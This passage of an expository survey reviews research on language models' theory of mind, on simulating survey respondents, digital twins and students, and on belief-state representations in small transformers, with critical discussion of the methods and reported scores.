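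Models may fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that frontier models often pass short false-belief stories but remain below people on harder benchmarks. Scores rose substantially when a separate system, PDDL-MIND, turned each story into a formal record of what happened and kept it up to date. The paper proposes this as a check for designers of future tests. If a verified record removes the errors, the benchmark mainly measured reading and keeping track of events, and only the errors that remain are good evidence of trouble reasoning about beliefs.

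This is a sensible check, but the line between tracking who was in the room and theory of mind isn't obvious. That tracking is a large part of what anyone, including a child, must do to understand a false-belief story.

### Predicting someone and acting on the prediction

A model can correctly state what someone believes or will do and then fail to use that information when choosing its own action. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent *functional* theory of mind. Researchers usually assume that a person who can predict an opponent will use the prediction.

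Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured literal theory of mind by how often a model predicted the next move. For functional theory of mind they used regret, the reward a player misses by not playing perfectly:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the player's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is what the best possible play would have earned. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper has no regret, while one who chooses at random loses 1 point per round on average.

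Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves, yet its regret was 0.97 points per round, hardly better than random play. If it had played the winning reply to each prediction, its regret would have been about 0.05. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1 predicted only 63.7% of the moves, but its regret was just 0.07. Following its predictions would have raised that to 0.54. Tests therefore need to measure prediction and play separately.

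The experiment clearly separates prediction from action, but it is a weak test of whether language models infer beliefs. An opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs worth inferring, and a simple table of past moves outperformed nearly all the language models.

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a more relevant test that reversed the false-belief task. The model had to create a belief in a character by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could send him there while the machine is in place, send him out, and then move the machine. Some tasks required up to three such beliefs at once, or a belief about another character's belief. Each of the 600 tasks also had a version in which the model read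 a story where the characters had already formed the same beliefs, then answered questions about those beliefs.

GPT-5 completed about 80% of the action tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. On false beliefs, its scores for acting and answering were too close to tell apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much worse at acting than answering, with about an eighth the odds of success. At that ratio, a model that passed 80% of the question versions would complete only about a third of the action versions. The gap that Riemer and colleagues found in older models has narrowed greatly in at least one newer model but hasn't disappeared.

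The comparison with people is rough because the human participants used a click-and-drag display and the models worked in text. People were more consistent than any model across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception.

### Guessing what real people think

The characters in these stories have only the beliefs their writers gave them. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' guesses with thoughts that real people reported. In the study, 1,058 people chatted with language models about tasks they chose. During the chats, they privately noted why they had sent a message or what they thought of a reply. One participant asked what looked like a routine question about preparing for a trip, but their note showed that they were an anxious and inexperienced traveller.

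Three models then guessed these thoughts from the conversations, and another model rated how similar each guess was to the participant's note on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 meant minimal overlap and 3 meant partial overlap. For participants' reasons, GPT-5.4 averaged 2.83, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.94 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 3.02. For their reactions, the averages were 2.36, 2.40 and 2.87, in the same order.

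These scores are low, but the task may be close to impossible for anyone, because people could send the same message for many different reasons. As with the couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiments, information from the person helped. When the models also saw the notes, their average score for predicting the user's next message rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. Jin and colleagues point out that writing notes may have changed what people thought, and that people can report only the thoughts they are aware of.

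*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used arguments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A model read the original post and one reply, then chose from four descriptions of what the poster would believe, feel or intend next. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the correct options from the poster's actual response, which the tested models didn't see. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with 83% on belief, 80.5% on intent and 59% on emotion. The best scores among three human participants were 85%, 85% and 65%, but each answered only 40 questions of each kind.

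Zamani and colleagues also ran three sizes of Qwen3.5, an open model, with and without written reasoning:

| Parameters | Belief, without reasoning | Belief, with reasoning | Emotion, without reasoning | Emotion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.0% | 63.5% | 25.25% | 25.0% |
| 35 billion | 71.75% | 69.75% | 35.75% | 41.25% |
| 397 billion | 80.5% | 79.0% | 41.0% | 48.75% |

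Reasoning helped the two larger models with emotions and slightly lowered all three models' scores on belief. Zamani and colleagues suggest that emotions depend on subtle cues that take careful thought to notice, while people tend to state their beliefs openly. That may be right, but each model answered only 6 to 10 fewer belief questions correctly out of 400, so each drop could easily be due to chance. The two larger models answered 22 and 31 more emotion questions correctly, which is better evidence of a real effect. The threads are public, and some may have been in the models' training data.

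### Matching people's answers or their computation

Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement about these tests comes from two different ideas of what it means for a model to have theory of mind. One is that the model infers the same mental states from an action as a person would, and the other is that it uses the same computation to infer them. Most claims that models have theory of mind are about the answers, while most claims that they lack it rely on altered stories to argue that the computations differ, so Kosinski and Ullman could both be right.

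Hu and colleagues prefer the second question, because a system can give the right answers for uninteresting reasons. For example, animals and children are thought to recognise themselves if they see a red dot on their forehead in a mirror and reach up to touch it. But an engineer could make a robot pass this test by programming it to touch its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. A related worry is "training away", in which developers update a model on the items it failed. Hu and colleagues compare this to correcting a multiplication table one entry at a time, which keeps improving a system's scores without teaching it to multiply.

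They also warn that altered stories may not test what researchers intend. A harder story may require knowledge of physics or a longer memory, and a model could fail for those reasons. A story's wording can also mislead. If a story about a clear bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents, a reader may reasonably wonder why the author mentioned this and decide that the label must be important.

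A model can also give correct answers that differ from people's. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave OpenAI models Birch and Bloom's story about Vicki's violin. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 0% to the violin's real location and about 100% to the place where Vicki had left it, regardless of what it had been told. It showed no curse of knowledge, so a model with a moderate bias would have been more like a person.

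The main difficulty with requiring a model to use the same computation as people is that theory-theorists and simulation theorists still disagree about what that computation is. The requirement, like Pylyshyn's strong equivalence, is also stricter than necessary for simulating a viewpoint. Altered stories remain useful under a looser standard, because a model that relies on a shortcut will fail when the shortcut leads to a different answer than the character's beliefs do.

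### Tracking beliefs and reasoning from them

In a false-belief story, the characters differ only in what they have seen or heard. If Galen took Maxi's place, he would also look for the chocolate where he had left it. A model can therefore pass by applying the same ordinary rules about seeing and remembering to every character. Nested beliefs give the model more to keep track of, but the characters still all reason in the same way.

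Galen's medical errors have a different source, which is his concepts and rules of inference. Suppose he and a bacteriologist examine the same coughing patient, and neither misses anything. Galen concludes that the patient has too much phlegm, while the bacteriologist suspects an infection. No one could predict this disagreement from a perfect record of what each of them saw. The ChangeMyView questions come closer to this, since the posters bring their own values to an argument, but a model only has to pick the right description from four.

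A model that reliably passes both the classic and the altered stories can keep what a character knows apart from what the model itself has read. It would need this ability to play Galen, who did not know about germs. Playing Galen would also require it to reason from the four humours to a diagnosis, which false-belief stories do not test.

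## Tests in which a language model answers as someone else

In a false-belief story, a model answers questions about a character. Researchers can also have it answer as a type of person or a specific individual, and compare its answers with what real people said. Many of these comparisons involve American voters, whom a model's training data covers extensively. Fewer involve people who follow a mistaken rule or an unfamiliar framework, which would be closer to answering as Galen.

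### Voters and other groups

A set of simulated survey respondents is known as a silicon sample. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short first-person descriptions of participants in American election surveys, with details such as race, age, party and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for...", or the equivalent for 2012 or 2020. The candidate it selected matched the participant's reported vote 85% of the time for 2012, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, an election held after its training text ended in 2019.

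These figures are less impressive than they look, because the descriptions included the person's party. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97% of strong partisans, but assuming that everyone votes for their own party's candidate would work about as well. For independents in 2020 it matched 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin. Argyle and colleagues wanted to reproduce patterns across groups and didn't claim to simulate individuals. GPT-3's overall vote shares were within about six percentage points of the real ones.

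They also had GPT-3 and real people each list four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Judges were about as likely to think a person had written GPT-3's lists (61.2%) as the human ones (61.7%). But they guessed the writer's political allegiance correctly less often for GPT-3's lists (52.8%) than for the human ones (60.1%). Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues measured a model's default opinions by asking it survey questions with no added context. They measured its steerability separately, by adding a description of a demographic group and checking whether the answers moved towards that group's, which they can do without matching them.

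Newer models are fairly good at predicting how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a specialised model small enough to run on a laptop got the direction of group differences right in 84.3% of cases. Claude Opus 5 scored 82.9% and Opus 5.5 80.9%, while a conventional statistical model using demographic data scored 76.8%. The language models therefore add some accuracy, but the statistical model achieves most of it without them. Matching the full pattern of answers is harder. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

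Some failures come from the prompt. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the respondent's country to the prompt raised it to 0.52. The original result is almost no evidence of what the model knew about Greek or Norwegian opinion, because the prompt had not specified which country to simulate.

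Researchers can also set up these simulations in many ways. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines whether four choices, including the model and the amount of demographic detail, could change the conclusions of one of Argyle and colleagues' studies. Three options for each choice would give 81 versions of the same simulation. Someone who tries them all and reports only the best match will make the model look more faithful than it is.

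### The right average with the wrong spread

A model can match a group's average answer perfectly while misrepresenting almost everyone in the group. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal to admit more immigrants from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and a model gives 100 answers as members of the same group:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
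| People | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 3.0 | 1.79 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

The averages are identical, but the real people are sharply divided, while most of the simulated people are indifferent. Forty real people favour the proposal, compared with ten simulated ones, so a politician who relied on the simulation would underestimate how many people support it.

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from 3,200 people with answers from four models playing 16 demographic identities, such as Black women or people with impaired vision. The questions included what life is like for someone with that identity and what they think about political issues. By nearly every measure, each model's answers were less varied than the people's, a problem the researchers call flattening.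 When they sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Making GPT-4 choose its tokens more randomly didn't solve the problem, because it started writing nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as the people's.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to. For several identities, GPT-4's answers were closer to these outsiders' imitations than to what members of the group wrote. In an answer about immigration, a model playing a person with impaired vision wrote that it could not "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border", which reflects a sighted person's idea of what a blind person must be thinking about.

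They attribute the problem to the training text, where outsiders are often the ones who use a group's label. People's names appear alongside what they write about themselves more often than these labels do. Prompts with a name such as "Darnell Pierre" often produced answers closer to those of real Black participants than prompts that specified "a Black man", which supports this explanation.

Their explanation for flattening is less convincing. They argue that training rewards a model for producing likely text, which discourages variety. But in pre-training, a model gets the best score when its probabilities match the actual frequencies. If 70% of a group would answer "yes" and a model gives "yes" probability $q$, its average loss is

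$$-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

This is 0.61 at $q = 0.7$ and 0.93 at $q = 0.95$, so pre-training penalises a model for exaggerating the majority view. Post-training is a more likely cause, and Wang and colleagues suspect it in the GPT models. If so, their prediction that newer models will have the same fault as the four they tested, all from 2023, depends on how developers post-train the newer models.

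### Simulating particular people

A digital twin is a model that answers as a particular real person after reading detailed information about them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, producing a transcript of about 6,500 words, then took surveys and played games for money. In the study's 2026 revision, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 150 questions from the long-running US General Social Survey as each participant. The researchers removed overlapping questions so that the model couldn't look up the answers.

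| Method of predicting a person's answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

An earlier version of the study became well known for a score of 85%, which was the twins' accuracy divided by how consistently people matched their own earlier answers. The best twins now score 92% by that calculation. But giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%, so the ratio makes any method look better than it is. A fairer scale sets the most common answer at 0% and people's own consistency at 100%. On that scale, the best twins score 67% and those given only demographic details score 5%.

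Demographic details alone thus gave Opus 5.5 almost no information about how individuals would differ, while a long interview gave it a lot. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews contain explicit answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A model can make such inferences about a person without reasoning as that person would.

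The richer twins' answers also came closer to the human level of variation. The standard deviation of simulated answers was 70% of the human figure with demographic details alone and 87% with the interview and surveys. Both kinds of twin were too consistent. The average strength of the correlation between answers to different questions was 0.12 among participants, 0.21 among the richer twins and 0.36 among the demographic ones. A real conservative, for instance, holds some views that other conservatives don't, and a model playing one from a brief description tends to leave these out.

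Peng, Gui and colleagues got much worse results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had previously answered more than 500 questions, and had GPT-4.1 take the same studies as a "digital twin" of each person. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Accuracy is one minus the average error as a fraction of the answer scale's range, so being one point out on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. Correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people.

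| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The earlier answers improved the correlation but hardly changed the accuracy. Peng and colleagues show how this can happen with an example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 ranks the two people correctly but is still off by one point each time.

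The models could account for some of the difference between the two projects, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no overall improvement over GPT-4.1. A more likely reason is that the participants' earlier answers contained little relevant information. Even a conventional statistical model given those answers and trained on up to 650 other participants' responses to the new question stayed below a correlation of 0.29. A perfect simulator might not do much better with the same information. Eyal and colleagues' couples had the same difficulty with opinions they hadn't discussed.

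### Predicting choices without the process

Psychology experiments can reveal more than surveys about how people reach their answers, because researchers design the choices to distinguish between ways of thinking. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained an open Llama model on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people left out of training better than existing psychological models did.

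The two-step task is one example of what such predictions involve. Suppose a player chooses between two doors. The left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one, but each occasionally leads to the other room. Either room may contain a prize, and the chances of finding one drift over time. A player goes through the left door, ends up in the blue room, and wins. A "model-free" player repeats whatever led to a prize, so picks the left door again. A "model-based" player realises that the right door is more likely to lead to the blue room, and switches. Most people fall somewhere between these strategies.

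According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's average prediction error on this task was 0.51, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each person's actual choice. This is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Centaur's choices also showed the same mixture of strategies as people's when it played the game itself. This is better evidence of simulation than the prediction score, because a model predicting someone's next choice can continue the pattern in that person's previous choices, while a model playing the game has to produce the pattern itself.

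*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour rather than cognition because it doesn't propose any mechanisms of thought. The same training could fit data from any domain, including data that no human produced. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also warns against treating a match with human answers as an explanation of them.

The objection is a good argument against calling Centaur a theory of the mind, since a psychologist who wants to know how people choose doorways gets only a network with billions of parameters. It is a weaker argument against Centaur's ability to simulate people, because some process inside the network produces the choices and, as with Block's machine, the outputs alone don't show what that process is. Centaur may also work less well in some domains than in others. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built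 on it did worse than the GPT twins, though this may be because the underlying Llama model is weaker or because the questions had an unfamiliar format.

Ordinary chatbots may be worse than Centaur at imitating people partly because of their post-training. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes results from Psych-201, a benchmark of human behaviour, in which post-training made models from several families behave less like people. Giving a chatbot a persona didn't make it better at predicting individuals. A chatbot's poor imitation is therefore weak evidence about what its base model could do.

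In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that simulations of society should reproduce how people reach their views as well as the views themselves. They give a hypothetical but believable example of a simulation that fails to do this. At a town-hall meeting about flood insurance, simulated renters, planners and rural residents all endorse the same subsidy in the name of "equity" and "resilience", and nobody mentions losing their home or their income from the land.

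Their remedy is to give each simulated person an explicit map of which beliefs depend on which. Researchers could then change one assumption and check whether the right conclusions change. Suppose two people oppose security cameras in their neighbourhood, one because she distrusts the police and the other because he hates being filmed. If a residents' group ran the cameras instead, she might change her mind, but he would still have his reason to object. A model that has learned only that both oppose the cameras would have no basis for predicting which of them would change their mind.

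One objection is that real people are inconsistent and often invent their reasons afterwards. Li and colleagues reply that human contradictions still have causes, such as conflicting loyalties, and that a simulation should reproduce those too. Their proposed test would be useful for any model, but a model may not need an explicit map to pass it, because a network could represent the same dependencies internally.

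### What the model brings to a role

When a language model plays a character, the model's own tendencies can look like the character's. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing the model's choices with and without the character's persona. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had each of six models continue every story by playing the main characters, each with a persona describing the character's traits, relationships, secrets and goals. Half were short stories published in 2026 and half unpublished Chinese scripts, and the researchers checked that none of the models could continue the originals. At each important choice, they also had the model choose without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and factual memories.

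Another model rated the actions on a five-step scale, from giving way to "crossing a line" by force, theft or deception, and judged which steps the persona would support. Among characters that passed checks on whether their personas were still present, 80% to 86% of actions fitted the persona, depending on the model tested. These rates are weak evidence of faithful role play, because actions chosen without the persona fitted it 72% to 81% of the time. The persona changed an action that didn't fit into one that did in only 7% to 18% of cases.

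One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. When interviewed during the story, she affirmed this every time and got full marks for staying in character. But when her persona called for force, she backed down, as the model did without the persona. Across all the characters, good interview scores didn't predict how much the persona affected choices. A model playing Galen could fail in the same way, by defending bleeding very well and then sending the patient home to rest.

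Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. This is broadly right, but the limit isn't strict. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so 80% of the time. Without the persona, the situation alone led the model to do so 66% of the time.

They also found that only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their main conflict. Most of the replays stalled. This is weaker evidence of the models' caution, because authors have to end their stories and nobody was directing the plot in the replays. People improvising the same characters might have stalled too, but the study didn't test this.

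### Knowing too much

A model playing someone ignorant has to avoid using much of what it knows. Peng and colleagues' twins did this badly, tending to display perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers, although the real participants didn't. The prompts included each participant's results on tests of cognitive ability, so the model had some indication of what that person would find difficult.

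The twins also reproduced some human biases only when the experiment was famous. People tend to keep a preselected option. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same effect. They were probably repeating the published result from their training data.

Park and colleagues found a similar problem in games with real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Their twins tended to favour whatever earned the most. Adding interviews and surveys didn't help, and none of the twins predicted people's choices noticeably better than the sample average did. An open model trained on other participants' choices was too generous instead. The interviews may be part of the problem, since what people say about their values doesn't always match what they do with money.

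Characters from the past pose the same difficulty, as the disclaimers in simulated 1914 prose showed. Keeping characters' knowledge separate is hard even within a single story. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 17% to 34% of characters failed the persona checks, depending on the model. Characters could fail by knowing facts from another character's description, but also by losing their own traits or relationships.

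### Students with a faulty rule

Simulated students provide a more precise test, because a student's misconception can determine exactly which wrong answer to expect. Trainee teachers could practise on simulated students whose mistakes were realistic. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) reviews attempts to build them. Early tutoring systems used hand-written lists of faulty rules, which were accurate but took a lot of work to write because the designers had to anticipate every error.

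Later systems used statistics instead. In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a student has some probability $p$ of having learned a skill. Students who have learned it still slip with probability $s$, and those who haven't guess correctly with probability $g$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$p(1-s) + (1-p)g.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $s = 0.1$ and $g = 0.2$, this is 62%. The formula predicts how often a student will be wrong, but not what her wrong answers will be.

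A language model can write the wrong answer, but it also has to follow the misconception consistently. Take the child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger:

| Problem | Correct answer | The child's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 26 |
| 94 − 57 | 37 | 43 |
| 58 − 32 | 26 | 26 |

The last problem matters as much as the others because the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer there. A model that gets it wrong is pretending to be bad at arithmetic rather than simulating this child. Adding remarks like "I'm confused about borrowing" would make the performance more convincing but no more accurate.

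One system in the review, Classroom Simulacra, is designed to learn from real students' mistakes. A model predicts a student's answer, compares the prediction with what the student actually wrote, and writes a note about what it got wrong. A second model uses the note to try again. The system stores the most helpful notes and uses them to predict new answers. This should make the simulated students less idealised, but a system can predict test scores accurately without reproducing the specific mistakes that students make.

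Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues list reliable evaluation among the field's unresolved problems. They cite an earlier review that found no formal validation in almost half the studies of simulated learners from 2010 to 2019.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can also test a model on an unfamiliar framework by changing the rules of a familiar one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), for example, Wu and colleagues had models add in base nine, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. In base nine, 27 + 45 is 73, but a model that adds in base ten will answer 72. GPT-4 was nearly perfect in base ten and considerably worse in base nine, which suggests that its ordinary arithmetic depended partly on familiarity. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes similar problems in several bases, such as 14 + 57 = 73 in base eight.

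*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave models invented rules that contradicted real facts. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning scored 74.8% on ordinary questions and 41.2% on the altered ones. A 3-billion-parameter model fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In their written reasoning, the models reverted to memorised facts instead of applying the new rules.

These models are very small by 2026 standards, so the results are a poor guide to what the best reasoning models can do. The best models would probably find base-nine addition easy, because the problem states the new rule and they can write out every carry and check it. But they can still miss a detail that ought to change the answer when nobody points it out, as GPT-5 and Claude did with the transparent containers in de Haan and colleagues' stories.

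Giving medical advice as Galen would is also a familiar task with altered rules. A fair test would first check that the model can state the relevant rules. It would then include both cases where Galen and a modern doctor would agree and cases where they would disagree, such as the fish packer's cough. A model that states the rules correctly but gives modern advice whenever the two disagree isn't applying them.

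A model's answers as Galen are much harder to check than its sums in base nine, because no living physician can confirm what Galen would have prescribed for a new patient. Researchers could compare the answers with his surviving case histories, but a general model has probably read them. To avoid this problem, they could train a model with some of those cases left out and then ask it, as Galen, to treat the missing patients.

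## Experiments on small networks trained to predict several agents

Historians know only some of Galen's rules, so nobody can work out exactly what a network that simulates him should contain. Some researchers avoid this problem by inventing very simple agents and training a small network to predict their output. Because they wrote the agents' rules, they can calculate what an ideal observer would believe about each agent after every token and look for those beliefs inside the network.

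### Belief states

The invented data usually come from a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random among a few states and emits a token at each move. An observer sees only the tokens. The hidden state can change with every token, whereas the author type in Andreas's toy experiment stayed the same for a whole article.

One such machine emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. It has three hidden states, depending on whether the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit comes next. Suppose an observer who knows these rules starts watching partway through, and so gives each state a probability of 1/3. The first token is a 0:

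| State before | Probability | Chance of emitting 0 | Product | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 0 next | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Fixed 1 next |
| Fixed 1 next | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | (impossible) |
| Random digit next | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Fixed 0 next |

The products add up to 1/2, the probability of seeing a 0. Dividing each product by 1/2 gives the new belief state, with a probability of 2/3 that the fixed 1 comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the next token is a 1, the observer can be certain that the random digit follows.

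In general, if the row of probabilities $\eta$ is the current belief state and the observer sees token $x$, the new belief state is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. The bottom line adds up the entries of the top line, so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

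A belief state can contain more than a prediction of the next token. For example, an observer who has just started watching and one who has seen a 0 and then a 1 both give the next token an even chance of being 0 or 1, but the second observer knows that the token after that will be a 0.

### Finding the beliefs in a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that the later experiments use. They trained a four-layer transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each token is strong evidence for one state. For instance, an observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees an A then assigns a probability of 0.85 to one state and 0.075 to each of the others.

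A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues used a linear probe to find a plane in the network's 64-number residual stream where its activity formed the same pattern. The probe still recovered the fractal when fitted on 20% of the inputs and tested on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the probe wasn't producing the pattern by itself.

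Mess3 is a poor test of whether the network represents beliefs. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that its belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent, so a linear probe can't distinguish between them.

A second process in the 2024 study avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. It has 36 belief states, many of which predict the same next token. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that another accounts for, so 1 is a perfect match.) They matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. The network therefore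 kept distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction and would matter only later. The probe recovered the whole pattern only from all the layers together.

### Several processes at once

A network that continues a scene with Galen and a bacteriologist has to keep track of both. Suppose an observer gives a probability of 0.8 that Galen has settled on phlegm and 0.3 that the bacteriologist has settled on tuberculosis. If the two judgements are independent, these two numbers are enough to calculate the probability of all four combinations. For example, the probability of both is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If Galen were more likely to settle on phlegm when the bacteriologist settled on tuberculosis, multiplying would give the wrong answer, and the observer would need three numbers.

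A factored representation stores a separate belief about each part, while a joint representation stores a probability for every combination. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these a transformer learns. They ran five hidden processes in parallel and merged their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts.

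A belief about each of the five processes takes two dimensions, so the factored representation needs 10. The joint one needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's residual stream. By the same measure, the joint representation would have needed 135. The residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation, but the results were similar in a network with 480.

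The beliefs also occupied largely separate directions. Shai and colleagues varied one process while holding the other four fixed, and recorded which dimensions of the residual stream changed. The five processes' dimensions totaled 14 when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only slightly. The network also learned a factored representation when the processes formed a chain in which each one depended on the outputs of those before it.

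In a further test, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, so separate beliefs about the five processes were no longer fully accurate. A genuine token is evidence about all five processes, while a random one is evidence about none. An observer can't tell which it has seen, so its beliefs about the five become linked. The networks still compressed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to that, and with heavier noise they expanded later, as they learned the links. Transformers therefore seem somewhat biased toward tracking things separately, even when this makes their predictions worse. If the same is true of language models, it would help them keep viewpoints apart but could also make them miss connections, such as the two physicians having compared notes.

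### Two agents that respond to each other

Unlike people in a conversation, the processes in that study never influenced each other in both directions. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents that respond to each other. Each agent is a transducer, which is like a hidden Markov model that also receives an input. The symbol it receives and its current memory state determine the probabilities of its reply and its next memory state. The two agents, T and U, each receive the other's replies as input. The network receives both agents' replies but not their memory states.

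One might expect beliefs about two such agents to become hopelessly entangled. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that they stay separate, provided that the observer sees every symbol and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents. The agents affect each other only through the symbols, which the observer has seen. Similarly, someone reading a full transcript of the consultation needs to know what Galen said in order to work out how the bacteriologist took it, but doesn't need to know what Galen privately thought. If $\eta^R_t$ is the belief about T's memory, written here as a column, the update uses only the symbol $x$ that T received and the symbol $y$ that it sent:

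$$\eta^R_{t+1} \propto \hat{T}^{(y|x)}\, \eta^R_t.$$

In the main experiment, T had three memory states and U had two. After training, linear probes recovered the beliefs about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, the probes scored at least 0.83 on the untrained network. The sequences were only eight steps long, so even random parameters probably preserve enough information about the recent symbols for a probe to estimate the beliefs fairly well. Training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280, which is better evidence.

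Their interventions provide stronger evidence. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and wrote it into the residual stream, leaving the belief about the other agent as it was. They then compared the network's output with the target, which is what an ideal observer with that mixture of beliefs would predict. The score is

$$1 - \frac{D(\text{edited output}, \text{target})}{D(\text{unedited output}, \text{target})},$$

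where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An edit with no effect scores 0%, and one that produces exactly the target scores 100%. The edits scored about 98%.

The network saw sequences often enough to memorise them. With six possible pairs of symbols at each of eight steps, there are about 1.7 million possible sequences, and training used 1.25 billion, so each appeared more than 700 times on average. But Ehrlich and colleagues tried partial edits, which blended the original belief with the new one. Most of the blends matched no sequence the agents could produce, so a network that had only memorised sequences would have had no stored answer for them. The output still closed 81% to 99% of the gap to the ideal prediction.

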